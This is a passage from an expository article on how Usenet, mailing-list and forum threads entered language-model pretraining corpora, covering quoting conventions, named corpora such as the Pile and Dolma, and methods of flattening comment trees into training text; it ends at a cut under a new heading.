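# How threaded forum archives in pretraining data shape language model dialogue habits

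## Threaded discussion and how language models learn from it

Threaded discussion is written conversation in which people answer one another's messages and the software keeps some record of which message answers which. It developed on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that began in 1980, and continues on mailing lists, web forums and sites such as Reddit. Much of it is archived, and some of those archives are in the training text of large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Companies turn these models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Assistants work through conversation, so it is reasonable to ask how much of their conversational manner comes from decades of online discussion between strangers.

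### Newsgroups, lists, forums and comment trees

A thread is a set of messages linked by replies. It starts with one message, and any message can receive several replies, so the thread forms a tree. Systems differ considerably in how accurately they record that tree.

A Usenet newsgroup is a named forum for one topic, such as rec.gardens. Usenet has no central site. Many servers hold copies of the messages, called articles, and pass new ones on to their neighbours. Under the current standard, *Netnews Article Format* (Murchison, Lindsey and Kohn, 2009), every article carries a unique identifier, and a reply carries a line headed "References" that identifies the article it answers. An early standard, RFC 850, whose text appears in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *References*, already required this line in replies and forbade it when someone raised a new subject. Under the current standard,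 however, an article that answers nothing may also have a References line, so the line is good evidence of a reply but not proof.

A mailing list sends each message by email to every subscriber. Email has similar identifiers, but older mail programs filled in the reply lines unreliably, so software rebuilding a thread sometimes has to rely on the subject line, treating "Curling leaves" and "Re: Curling leaves" as one conversation. This method fails when somebody edits the subject. According to TidBITS's *Usenet News Basics*, newsreading programs of the time made it easy to move to the next message in a thread, while in an email program this was "generally difficult or impossible".

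Web forums keep all their posts on one website. Many show a topic as a flat list in order of posting, where a quotation or a name in a reply may be the only sign of whom it answers. Reddit and Hacker News use a voted comment tree, which stores one parent for every comment and displays replies indented beneath the comment they answer. Readers vote comments up or down, and the site uses the votes to decide which appear first. Of the four formats, this one gives researchers the most clearly structured data, along with a popularity score that Usenet never had. Commenters also have less reason to quote, since their replies appear beneath the comment they are answering.

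### Quoting

Usenet articles reached different sites in different orders, so a reader could easily see a reply before the message it answered. *Email Quotes and Inclusion Conventions*, a chapter of the Jargon File (a long-running glossary of programmers' slang), describes early posts that consisted of little more than "No, that's wrong", with nothing to show what was wrong. Around 1984, new posting software began to insert the earlier article into replies automatically. Posters were supposed to delete all but the relevant lines, but careless ones left in the entire article, even when their reply was only a few words long.

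Writers usually mark quoted text with the character ">" at the start of a line. *Son of 1036* (Spencer, 2010), a Usenet specification published from a much older draft, recommends the mark for every quoted line, even an empty one. In nested quoting, someone quotes a message that already contains a quotation, and the older lines gain a second mark. An attribution line, such as "Jane wrote", comes before a quotation and identifies its author.

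An invented thread of three messages shows how the parts fit together. Jane asks a question, Tom answers it, and Ruth answers Tom. Ruth's article contains the other two:

```
From: Ruth
Newsgroups: rec.gardens
Subject: Re: Curling tomato leaves
References: <jane1@example.org> <tom1@example.org>

Tom wrote:
> Jane wrote:
>> My tomato leaves are curling. Am I watering too much?
>
> Probably. Let the soil dry out between waterings.

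Not in July. In hot weather they curl to save water.

-- 
Ruth, Leeds
```

Jane wrote the lines with two marks, Tom wrote those with one, and Ruth wrote those with none. Each attribution line has one fewer mark than the words it introduces, because the person quoting those words added it. Tom's article looked like the middle of this one with one mark removed from each line, and Jane's contained only her question. Anyone who reads the three articles in order therefore sees that question three times.

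Real threads are seldom so neat. Spencer warns that inner attribution lines often disappear when people trim a quotation, and that neither readers nor software should assume the remaining ones are accurate. People have also used tabs, vertical bars and the quoted person's initials in place of ">". Gellens (2004), in *The Text/Plain Format and DelSp Parameters*, defines the depth of a quotation as the number of ">" characters at the start of the line, with no spaces between them. Under this definition, a line that begins "> >" is one level deep, though many people typed it to mean two. A program that counts marks to work out who is speaking will therefore sometimes credit the wrong person.

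Ruth put her reply under the quotation, which is called bottom posting. If she had cut Tom's message into pieces and answered each piece beneath it, that would have been interleaved posting, which *Email Quotes and Inclusion Conventions* describes as preferred and conversational. Top posting puts the reply first and the whole earlier message below it. The same chapter calls top posting "strongly deprecated" and attributes it to the design of Microsoft Outlook, but it became the norm in business email and spread from there to many lists. A program that reads a top-posted message from beginning to end reaches the answer before the question.

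The last two lines of Ruth's article are her signature, a block of text that posting software adds to everything a person sends. By convention, the signature follows a line containing two hyphens and a space. Spencer gives four lines as a common limit on its length.

### Etiquette and flaming

Since almost anyone could post, regular users wrote guides for newcomers. In *Netiquette Guidelines*, Hambridge (1995) told people to read a group for a month or two before posting, to avoid "Me Too" messages that only agree with an earlier post, and to write more new text than they quoted. Ruth breaks that last rule, with eighteen quoted words and eleven new ones. Hambridge also told moderators to post their group's FAQ, a list of common questions with answers, at regular intervals, so near-identical copies pile up in any archive. The guide reminded posters that groups and lists "are frequently archived"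 and that their words might last a very long time.

Crossposting is another source of apparent repetition. A crossposted message is a single article sent to several newsgroups at once. In *A Primer on How to Work With the Usenet Community*, Von Rospach asked people to crosspost rather than post a separate copy to each group, so that subscribers to more than one group would see the message only once. Separate copies have different identifiers, so software that looks for duplicates by comparing identifiers will miss them.

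Where people followed it, some of this advice changed what the public record contains. Von Rospach complained that dozens of people would post the same answer to a question, and advised them to send answers privately and let the person who had asked post a summary. Hambridge told two people in a disagreement to continue it by mail. The first rule takes plain, helpful answers out of the archive and the second takes out quarrels, so it is hard to say whether quarrels ended up with a larger or smaller share. Templeton's *Dear Emily Postnews*, a 1991 satire that gives deliberately terrible advice, suggests that their share grew, because a poster who is polite, reasoned and to the point "may only get mailed replies", while an outrageous one gets plenty of public responses. This is a joke by an experienced user and not a measurement of what people posted.

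Flaming is the posting of insults or deliberately hostile replies, and a flame war is a sustained exchange of them. The guides advised against it. Hambridge told people to wait overnight before answering in anger and to stay out of flame wars altogether, but also suggested that anyone with very strong feelings could put them between the words "FLAME ON" and "FLAME OFF". Von Rospach describes recurring episodes in which one correction of somebody's spelling set off weeks of mutual correction. According to Living Internet's *Netiquette Of Sending*, however, some people supported flaming as a way to enforce good manners.

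Guides of this kind are evidence of what regular users approved of and what annoyed them. An author who forbids "Me Too" posts has presumably seen a lot of them, but a reader can't tell from the rule how common they were, or how their frequency differed between a programming group and a political one. Measuring how rude or agreeable Usenet was requires counting messages.

### How a language model learns from a thread

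A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it does this at each position in a huge collection of text called the corpus. The training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

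Suppose the text so far is Ruth's article up to the blank line before her reply, and the next word is "Not". If the model gave that word a probability of 0.02, the penalty (using natural logarithms) is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The procedure uses "Not" as the target only because it came next in the text, regardless of whether it is polite or correct.

Some parts of the article are much easier to predict than others. After "Tom wrote:" and a line break, a ">" is close to certain, and a model trained on many such articles will incur almost no penalty for it. Jane's question is hard to predict from Ruth's article alone, although the subject line gives some hints. If the training document also contains Jane's original message, the model can lower its penalty by copying, which matters a good deal for what quoting may teach. Ruth's reply follows a question and an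 answer, and the next person at that point might thank Tom, correct him, tell a joke or insult him. To keep its average penalty low, the model has to assign probabilities to these continuations that roughly match how often people wrote them in similar places.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text in Jane's voice, Tom's or Ruth's, depending on the context, though none of these voices is its own. A base model that can write a convincing flame has learned what flames look like and where they occur. Whether it writes one in answer to a courteous question depends on how often courteous questions met with flames in the corpus and how closely the present conversation resembles those threads. Base models also commonly write more than one person's turn. Given Jane's question, one may write Tom's answer and then Ruth's objection, because pretraining doesn't tie it to a single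 role.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards that a program or another model assigns. The assistant learns to write only one participant's part of the conversation and to stop when its turn is over. Most people have only used post-trained models.

### Dialogue habits and their possible causes

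Dialogue habits are measurable tendencies in conversation. Five of them matter here.

| Habit | What a researcher can measure | In the tomato thread |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | Whether the model stops after its own turn or writes the other person's as well | Stopping after Tom's answer, or going on to invent Ruth's |
| Answer shape | Length, order and layout, including point-by-point replies | Tom gives a verdict first and advice second |
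| Repetition of the other speaker | How much of the other person's wording comes back in the reply | Ruth repeats everything before adding her own line |
| Hostility or politeness | Human ratings, or a classifier's score for rudeness, insult or hate (toxicity) | "Not in July" is blunt, though no insult |
| Agreement | How often the reply accepts what the other person said, rightly or wrongly | Tom accepts Jane's guess and Ruth rejects it |

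Finding one of these habits in an assistant is much easier than finding where it came from. For example, an assistant's habit of restating the user's question before answering resembles Usenet quoting and may come from it, but pretraining data contains many other kinds of dialogue. People also repeat each other's words in novels, plays, film scripts, interviews and court transcripts. Newer corpora include logs of earlier chatbots that users have posted online, so a model can pick up an assistant's manner in pretraining, before any developer has trained it to be one. Post-training is another possible source. If the people who compared answers preferred those that began with a restatement, that preference alone could produce the habit, even in a model that had never seen a forum.

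These explanations are compatible. A model may learn several ways of answering in pretraining, and post-training may then reinforce one of them. In that case, removing the forums would change the habit only if the model could not learn the same way of answering from the rest of the corpus.

Documents about a corpus can show that it contained forum text. Studies of formatting and deduplication (the removal of repeated text) can show what form that text had by the time a model was trained on it, and theory can identify what a model could learn from that form. Experiments that change the training text and hold everything else fixed are the most direct test of cause. Analysis of a model's internals can connect a trait to particular data, while observation of finished models shows only that a habit exists. Much of the experimental work used Reddit, Twitter/X or the anonymous message board 4chan,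 where nested quoting like Ruth's is rare, so its findings on hostility or agreement apply better to Usenet than any findings on quotation.

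## How Usenet, mailing lists and forums entered training corpora

A thread can end up in training data only if somebody kept it. In the early years of Usenet few people did, because servers had little storage and routinely deleted old articles to make room for new ones. A few archivists saved most of what survives from that time.

### Who kept the messages

The best-known early archive is UTZOO, from the University of Toronto's zoology department, where Henry Spencer kept Usenet articles on 141 magnetic tapes. Vice reports that the tapes held about 2.1 million posts from February 1981 to June 1991. The same article later gives a figure of nearly 26.3 million for the same groups, but the lower number agrees with a 2015 blog post. *The Usenet Archive* counts about 2 million messages and calls the collection "frustratingly incomplete".

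In March 1995 a company called Deja News began to keep new articles indefinitely and let anyone search them, including by author. Some users objected, so the company agreed not to archive any article with the header line "X-No-Archive: yes". Other archives voluntarily adopted the same rule. The line protected only the article it was in. If Jane had used it for her question about tomato leaves and Tom had quoted her, an archive would omit her article but keep her words in his. Some quotations in these archives therefore have no original there, and a program that matches quotations to their sources will fail on them.

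Google bought the Deja News archive in February 2001. By the end of that year it had added the UTZOO posts and other people's collections, and its Google Groups site covered Usenet from May 1981 onwards. Google Groups stopped taking new Usenet posts in February 2024, but the old ones are still readable there.

Usenet posts are harder to get in bulk. In *net news*, a message to a mailing list about internet history, Bowling (2026) wrote that commercial Usenet services cover the years from 2003 and that crawling Google's pages looked like the best way to get earlier posts. This is one participant's opinion, and other large collections exist. Jozef Jarosciak, a systems architect in Ontario who put the UTZOO posts online in searchable form, had 317 million posts from 10,000 newsgroups on his site when Vice wrote about it.

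### Collections made for research

Researchers trained models on Usenet long before anyone built a chatbot from forum text. *Testimole-Conversational* (Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti, 2026) describes how Lund and Burgess collected 131 million words of Usenet in February 1995 for HAL, a model that represented a word's meaning by counting which other words appeared near it. HAL produced no text, so it had no dialogue habits to acquire. Researchers valued Usenet then because it was conversational and covered many subjects, and people who build corpora today give much the same reasons for choosing Reddit or Hacker News.

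The psychologists Cyrus Shaoul and Chris Westbury compiled a far larger collection. The University of Alberta's *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)* covers 47,860 English-language newsgroups from October 2005 to January 2011. Its download page lists over 7 billion words, while the University of Helsinki's VARIENG catalogue entry, *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (WestLabUSENET)*, lists 6.09 billion words in 22.8 million texts.

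Shaoul and Westbury built the corpus for computational models of language, and much of their processing makes it less useful for studying conversation. To protect posters' privacy, they removed every header, including the References lines that connect a reply to its parent. They left out messages of under 500 words, which must have excluded most ordinary replies, and removed quoted lines and repeated paragraphs, which shrank the corpus considerably. The remaining text is a good record of the words people used on Usenet but preserves little of how they answered one another. The licence also forbids commercial use.

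Pushshift archived Reddit much as Deja News had archived Usenet, but it also offered the whole collection for download. When Jason Baumgartner and colleagues described the project in 2020, it had about 650 million posts and 5.6 billion comments, the oldest from 2005. It kept Reddit's scores and parent links, so anyone could rebuild the comment trees. This convenience is probably a major reason Reddit, rather than Usenet, became the usual source of threaded text for language models.

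### Threads that developers chose to include

Threaded text gets into a pretraining corpus in two ways. Developers may add a copy of a site's discussions as a named source, and they usually publish its size. Discussions may also come in with the billions of pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that began in 2007. Nobody counts these discussions separately, so they are much harder to trace than the named sources.

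Gao, Biderman and colleagues, in *The Pile*, combined 22 sources into a corpus of 825 GiB in 2020 (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). Four of the sources are archives of people writing to one another:

- Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to Buddhism, provides 32.2 GiB.
- Chat logs from channels about Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, provide 5.5 GiB.
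- Hacker News comment trees provide 3.9 GiB.
- The Enron emails, a collection of messages from inside the American energy company, provide 0.9 GiB.

Together these four sources make up 5.2% of the raw text. Gao and colleagues doubled their weight, so each appears twice in one pass through the corpus and their share rises to 6.8%. Stack Exchange accounts for about three quarters of that share.

The Ubuntu logs contain conversations without threads. Lines appear in the order people send them, often with several conversations interleaved, and the software doesn't record which line answers which. The average Ubuntu document in the Pile is about 545 KiB long, while the average Hacker News document is under 5 KiB. Training on the chat logs would expose a model to many short turns and many speakers, but very little quotation.

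Gao and colleagues included Hacker News because they thought it offered "high quality dialogue and debate on niche topics", and they added the Enron emails because their other data typically lacked email. The second reason suggests that they had no sizeable collection of mailing lists, which would have supplied plenty of email.

OpenWebText2, another part of the Pile, consists of outside web pages linked in Reddit posts. Gao and colleagues used the votes on those posts to decide which pages to include. The dataset does not contain the discussions beneath the links. When developers say they used Reddit to build a corpus, they may mean only that they used it to select web pages in this way.

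Two Google models from 2022 had much more conversation in their training text. According to Google's papers, dialogue from public forums made up half of the pretraining data for LaMDA, a model intended for conversation, and social media conversations in many languages made up half of the 780 billion tokens for PaLM, a general-purpose model. Neither paper names the sites, and "public forums" could cover many kinds of site. Google had held a Usenet archive for two decades by then, but that does not prove it trained either model on the archive.

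Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained OPT, a set of models from Meta, on a corpus of about 180 billion tokens that included Pushshift's Reddit collection and the Pile's copy of Hacker News. They don't give a separate size for either source. They kept only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut the Reddit data by about 66%. They left out several parts of the Pile, including Stack Exchange, the Ubuntu logs and the Enron emails, because some had made training unstable and others seemed unsuitable. They don't say which reason applied to which source.

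Meta's next family of models, LLaMA, was trained on Stack Exchange but not on Reddit discussions. Meta didn't release the training text, but other developers built an open imitation of it called RedPajama. In a RedPajama sample that follows LLaMA's mix of sources, 2% comes from Stack Exchange and 82% from two web crawls, according to *Two are better than one* (2024), a study of how to make models handle longer documents.

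Reddit returned as a named source in Dolma, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, made for its OLMo models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (*Dolma*, 2024) took posts and comments dated December 2005 to March 2023 from Pushshift. They report 378 million posts and 80 billion tokens in the text, but 377 million and 89 billion in a summary table. By the table's figures, Reddit accounts for 8.6% of Dolma's documents but only 2.9% of its tokens, because Reddit comments are short compared with web pages.

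These documents are still long for Reddit comments, averaging about 190 words in the same table, because Soldaini and colleagues filtered out short and unpopular comments. Pushshift already had billions of comments by 2020, so Dolma contains a small and unusual part of Reddit. Attributing a trait of an OLMo model to "Reddit" therefore means attributing it to that part, not to the site as a whole.

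The Allen Institute later dropped the separate Reddit source. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with a main pretraining mixture of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and Wikipedia. Forum pages can still enter it as web pages.

Copyright determines what is in the two most recent corpora. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted only public-domain and openly licensed text. The collection includes 165 GB of online discussion from Stack Exchange, the Ubuntu chat logs and GitHub, where programmers discuss faults and proposed changes in one another's code. This is about 2% of the collection before filtering, or 6% excluding source code. The researchers expected forums to help models "follow conversational structure", and they trained two models, both called Comma, on a filtered version of the collection.

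Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) included the Pile's copy of Stack Exchange in *Common Corpus*, a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens. Stack Exchange is one of four web sources that together contribute 73 billion tokens, so it makes up less than 3.7% of the collection. They trained two small models on the collection.

| Corpus or model | Threaded or conversational sources | Size | Share of the whole | Figures from |
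|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Stack Exchange, Ubuntu chat, Hacker News, Enron email | 42.5 GiB | 6.8% after weighting | Gao and colleagues |
| LaMDA | "Public forums", unnamed | Not stated separately | 50% | Google's LaMDA paper |
| PaLM | Social media conversations, unnamed | About 390 billion tokens | 50% | Google's PaLM paper |
| OPT | Reddit, Hacker News | Not stated separately | Not stated | Zhang and colleagues |
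| RedPajama sample with LLaMA's recipe | Stack Exchange | About 0.4 billion of 20 billion tokens | 2% | *Two are better than one* |
| Dolma | Reddit | 89 billion tokens | 2.9% | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Common Pile | Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, Ubuntu chat | 165 GB | About 2% before filtering | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | Stack Exchange | Under 73 billion tokens | Under 3.7% | Langlais and colleagues |

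None of these developers names Usenet or a public mailing list as a source, which makes it harder to argue that assistants got their manner from newsgroups. The documents show that many models were trained on Stack Exchange and several on Reddit or Hacker News, but people on those sites rarely quote in the nested style of Ruth's article. If the models' training data included much nested quotation, most of it probably came from ordinary web pages.

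Half of PaLM's training text was conversation, compared with a few per cent in the named sources of the later open corpora. A finding about one model may therefore not apply to another, even if the developers of both say they used forum data.

### Threads that arrive with the rest of the web

Forum topics and mailing-list archives are ordinary web pages, so a crawler that follows links will collect them along with other pages. Bowling's message, for example, is on a public page, with its new text below two earlier messages. Each line of the more recent one begins with ">", and each line of the older one begins with "> >", the form that Gellens's definition miscounts.

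Common Crawl doesn't label forum or mailing list pages, so researchers need another way to find them. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2024) counts documents and tokens by internet domain in several corpora, including C4, a cleaned web corpus that Google researchers made from Common Crawl. C4's ten most common domains are mostly news sites, along with Wikipedia and Google's patent search, and include no forum or mailing list archives.

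Thousands of small forums could add up to a large total in C4 without any one of them getting near the top ten domains. The most frequent domain supplies under 0.05% of the documents, and half of the 15.7 million domains contribute fewer than a thousand tokens each.

In RedPajama, by contrast, stackoverflow.com, the programming site of the Stack Exchange network, is among the most common domains by documents and by tokens, and math.stackexchange.com is among the top ten by tokens. These sites rank high because RedPajama's developers deliberately added Stack Exchange, so the rankings can't be used to estimate how many forum pages came from the web crawl.

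Repeated phrases are a better guide to how many ordinary pages have space for comments. Elazar and colleagues also listed the most common ten-token sequences in each corpus. One in C4 begins "You can follow any responses to this entry", a notice that many WordPress blogs display near their comments. It occurs about 752,000 times, or roughly once for every 485 documents.

In OSCAR, another corpus made from Common Crawl, a sequence that includes "You are commenting using your" occurs 13.6 million times. It comes from the WordPress comment form, which repeats the words for each login method, so the number of pages is several times smaller. Some of those pages may have no comments.

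A good deal of conversation on the web may be attached to pages outside forums. OSCAR's top ten domains by tokens include several blogs, among them the recipe site Smitten Kitchen, that are not in its top ten by documents. These blogs must have unusually long pages, most likely because of readers' comments.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of machine-written pretraining data, gives two estimates of how much of the web text in RedPajama is conversation. The first, based on 10,000 samples labeled by GPT-4o, is less than 2.7%. The second, the sum of four classes of page format, is 3.67%, which the researchers used as the baseline in their experiments.

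Neither number measures forums alone. A search for conversation in general will also find interviews, film dialogue and speech transcripts, and may miss a forum page where one person posted long instructions and two others thanked them.

Sorting by format has problems too. *Organize the Web* (2025) defined format classes for Common Crawl pages, but merged comment sections and discussion forums because model predictions were uncertain between the two. With classes like these, a debate under a newspaper article gets the same label as a thread on a gardening forum, and a page gets only one label even if it is half article and half comments.

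How forum text entered the training data also depends on which RedPajama corpus was used. *RedPajama* (2024) covers two corpora, the first of which includes Stack Exchange as a separate source, while the second comes entirely from the web.

If the estimates of 2.7% to 3.67% held for Dolma's 2,479 billion tokens of web pages, those pages would contain 67 to 91 billion tokens of conversation, about as much as Dolma's Reddit source. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from a corpus that was filtered differently, and they are shares of samples rather than tokens. But it suggests that deleting Reddit from Dolma would leave roughly half of the conversation in place. An experiment that removes only the named forum sources could therefore easily underestimate how much a model learns from forums.

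### Two corpora that do contain Usenet

The largest Usenet collection available for training is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. It contains 103.1 billion tokens in 408 million posts from 18,347 newsgroups, covering 1980 to 2013, according to AI-Radar's news article *An Unprecedented Resource for On-Premise LLM Fine-Tuning*. Posts average about 250 tokens, and 96.6% of the text is English. Samples of 5,000 posts from each top-level group of newsgroups are free, but the full set requires a licence.

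By these figures the corpus is slightly larger than Dolma's Reddit source, though the two counts come from different tokenizers. The computing groups account for 10.3 billion tokens, the science groups for 3.3 billion, and those on hobbies, sport and the arts for 16.5 billion. More than two thirds of the text must therefore come from other parts of Usenet, so the corpus is not mainly programmers helping each other.

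The dataset's page, *Usenet Corpus 1980 2013*, shows sample rows, each with an identifier, newsgroup, date, author, subject and text. There is no References field, so anyone who wanted to rebuild the threads would have to match subject lines. The sample rows include questions, technical answers, insults, job advertisements and a notice for an anime convention.

Most replies in the sample keep their attribution line but have lost the quotation that should follow it. Most likely, somebody removed every line beginning with ">", because some quotations marked with a colon remain. If Ruth's article had gone through this process, the training text would have "Tom wrote:" followed directly by Ruth's own sentence, and a model would be trained to predict a reply where Tom's words belong. Despite its size, this corpus would be a poor choice for testing whether nested quotation teaches a model to repeat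 people.

AI-Radar links only one model to the corpus, a version of Google's open model Gemma 4 that a Hugging Face community member fine-tuned on a sample. Fine-tuning a finished model this way can give it a Usenet style, but the result isn't evidence of how Usenet data affects a model during pretraining. HDTenEightyP's *NetNews*, a second dataset on Hugging Face, contains posts in English, German and Finnish from CDs of Usenet articles that Sterling Software produced.

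The Italian collection by Rinaldi and colleagues is better documented. It has 468 million posts (62 billion tokens) from web forums and 89 million (20 billion tokens) from Usenet. They gathered it between February and May 2024. They could often use one script for several forums that ran on the same software, adjusting it where administrators had customised their sites. The oldest posts date from 1996. In this corpus, Usenet peaked in 2003, forums overtook it around 2004, and forums peaked in 2008.

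Forum threads in the collection have 18.5 posts on average, and Usenet threads have about six. The technology site hwupgrade supplies around 15% of the forum text. Politics makes up about 9% of the forum text and is the largest topic on the Usenet side. Each record includes a post's thread and its position in that thread but not which post it replies to, so Usenet's branching discussions are stored as flat lists.

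Rinaldi and colleagues hope that informal dialogue will be useful for chatbots, and that the way moderators calm heated discussions will give models hints about handling hostile language. They haven't tested either hope, and they name no model trained on the corpus. They warn that they left offensive posts in. They plan to share the corpus only with researchers who apply and agree to non-commercial terms, although their paper gives an address where the files were already available.

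These collections make an experiment with real Usenet text possible. They don't show that any well-known model learned from one.

### Licences, lawsuits and what companies disclose

In 2023, Reddit began to charge for large-scale access to its data and cut off Pushshift. Dolma's Reddit posts end in March of that year. Reddit then announced agreements to sell data access, with Google in February 2024, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and with OpenAI in May. Stack Overflow, the company that runs Stack Exchange, made deals with the same two companies in the same months.

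Reddit also sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had taken its users' posts without permission to train Claude, which Anthropic disputed. In October 2025 it sued the search company Perplexity and three firms it accused of collecting Reddit text from Google's search results. These agreements and complaints are evidence that companies value the data, but readers can learn very little from them about how much of it went into a particular model, or whether it went into pretraining at all, since a company may also license posts to show them in search results or answers.

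Each site's terms matter more for open corpora. Stack Exchange publishes its users' questions and answers under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse, so Kandpal and colleagues could include them. They rejected a Hacker News dataset because they couldn't be confident that the people who owned the text had granted its licence.

Usenet would be hard to clear by that standard, because its vast number of authors never agreed to a common licence and nobody could now find most of them. HDTenEightyP lists the NetNews dataset under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, but an uploader can't grant rights that belong to the original posters. Similarly, Kandpal and colleagues point out that Dolma's licence covers the compilation and leaves the copyright in each document with its author.

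Access to ordinary web pages is also shrinking. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and that 5% was fully blocked. Developers who kept earlier crawls still have the older pages, so a forum that now blocks crawlers may continue to influence new models.

The companies behind the most widely used assistants publish much less about their training data than the developers of open corpora do. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size. Many companies that released downloadable models disclosed hardly any more. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 without its training data or enough detail to reproduce it.

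Some companies state how many tokens they trained on. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. The entire Usenet Corpus, at 103 billion tokens, would make up 0.3% to 0.7% of such a total, so an outsider cannot tell from the total whether Usenet was included.

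## How a thread is turned into training text

A language model trains on a sequence of tokens, but a thread is a tree of messages. Whoever prepares the data has to decide what order to put the messages in and how much of the tree to leave out. This step, called linearization, can turn the same Reddit threads into whole conversations for one model and isolated comments for another. Filters then delete comments that are too short, too unpopular or oddly punctuated. With ordinary web pages, a program has to find the conversation on the page before linearization.

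### Six versions of one thread

Suppose Jane had asked about her tomatoes on a site with votes, and that one more person had replied.

| Writer | Replies to | Votes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | Nobody (opening post) | 20 | My tomato leaves are curling. Am I watering too much? |
| Tom | Jane | 5 | Probably. Let the soil dry out between waterings. |
| Ruth | Tom | 2 | Not in July. In hot weather they curl to save water. |
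| Omar | Jane | 12 | Look under the leaves for aphids. |

Developers have used or tested at least six ways of turning such a tree into documents.

| Method | Resulting documents | What the model can't learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| OPT: longest chain | Jane, Tom, Ruth | That Omar replied |
| Dolma: atomic content | Jane; Tom; Ruth; Omar (four documents) | Who was answering whom |
| Dolma: partial threads | Jane; Tom and Ruth; Omar (three documents) | What Tom and Omar were answering |
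| Dolma: full threads | Jane, Tom, Ruth, Omar, with indentation | Nothing is missing |
| Falcon: tree mask | Jane, Tom, Ruth, Omar, with side branches hidden | Any influence of Tom or Ruth on Omar |
| LLaMA's Stack Exchange format | Jane, Omar, Tom | That Ruth objected |

Under the longest-chain rule that Zhang and colleagues used for OPT, each message in the document answers the one before it, so the model gets a real conversation. The rule drops Omar's reply, the most popular one, because nobody answered it. Over millions of threads, the rule favours long exchanges. People often keep replying because they disagree, so it could raise the share of arguments in the training text.

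Soldaini and colleagues tried three formats for Dolma. Atomic content makes every post and every comment a separate document. Partial threads join comments into a dialogue, up to a maximum depth, but leave the opening post on its own. Full threads put the post and all its comments in one document, indented like computer code to show each comment's depth. Only the full format puts Jane's question in the same document as an answer to it. In the partial format, the dialogue starts with Tom's "Probably", and nothing in the document shows what was probable.

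Conversation made up about 5% of the training mix for Falcon, a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) explain that earlier developers, including those of LaMDA and PaLM, had sampled single paths through each tree. This method either leaves out some paths or repeats the messages that several paths share. Using both paths through the tomato thread means including Jane's question twice, and a post with 200 direct replies would appear 200 times.

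Falcon's developers avoided the repetition by limiting which earlier words the model could use. Language models of this kind predict each token from earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, and a mask can make some of those earlier tokens unavailable. The developers wrote out each thread depth first, following one branch to its end before starting the next, which gives the order Jane, Tom, Ruth, Omar. They then set the mask so that a token could draw on an earlier one only if the earlier one belonged to the same comment or to a comment above it on the same branch. The model can therefore use Jane's and Tom's messages when predicting Ruth's words, but only Jane's message and what Omar has written so far when predicting Omar's, even though Tom's and Ruth's messages come in between.

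The model also receives each token's position as a number. If the numbering continued from the end of Ruth's reply to the start of Omar's, Omar's reply would seem to come long after the question. Almazrouei and colleagues therefore numbered tokens by their depth in the tree. If Jane's post is 12 tokens long, Tom's reply and Omar's both start at position 13. The model can then train on two ordinary conversations, even though the document contains the question only once.

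The method is efficient, but brief experiments showed no benefit on zero-shot tasks, in which a model gets no worked examples. The method also assumes that people respond only to the messages above theirs, but Omar may well have read Tom's advice before suggesting something else.

Stack Exchange threads are easier to flatten because the answers already form a list under the question. For LLaMA, Meta's developers sorted each list by score, highest first, so Omar would come before Tom. Ruth's objection is a comment on an answer, so it isn't in the list. A model trained on such documents should learn to produce a popular kind of answer straight after a question, then a second answer after the first. A base model that answers the same question twice may be reproducing this layout.

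### Dolma's comparison of formats

Soldaini and colleagues compared their three formats by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens, keeping the architecture and training settings the same. The models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time. Separate posts and comments gave better results than either kind of joined thread, so the developers chose this "atomic" format for the corpus.

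The main paper illustrates this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The appendix has curves for HellaSwag and five other tests, mostly of school science and common sense. It also has curves for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), on eleven text collections. The text ranks the formats but does not give the margins between them.

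The researchers suggest two possible causes. One, given in the main text, is that the artificial formatting needed to join a thread harms training. The other, given in an appendix, is that dialogue formats may bring in undesirable content, "such as short and repeated comments".

If indentation did the harm, a plainer layout might fix it, but if short comments did, any format that preserves whole conversations will have the same problem, because conversations are full of "thanks" and "same here". The 2,048-token limit may also have contributed. In a longer thread, the model would reach the later comments without the opening post in its context, and the full format would lose its main advantage. Soldaini and colleagues left the question to future work.

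None of the tests required a model to hold a conversation. Four of the eleven perplexity collections come from social media or forums, including 4chan and Twitter, but low perplexity on them shows only that a model predicts such posts well. The ablation therefore doesn't show which format makes a model better at conversation. Zhang and colleagues did test OPT on dialogue, but they had trained it on only one format, so their results don't show this either.

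Because Dolma's format puts each Reddit turn in its own document, the data contains no exchanges between people, except where a commenter quotes somebody. A model can learn from it how Reddit users explain things, how much they write at a time and how they sound when annoyed. It can't learn when they agree with the previous speaker, whose words are in another document. It might learn to stop after one turn, since every document ends there, but it wouldn't learn from this when to let someone else talk.

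### Which comments survive

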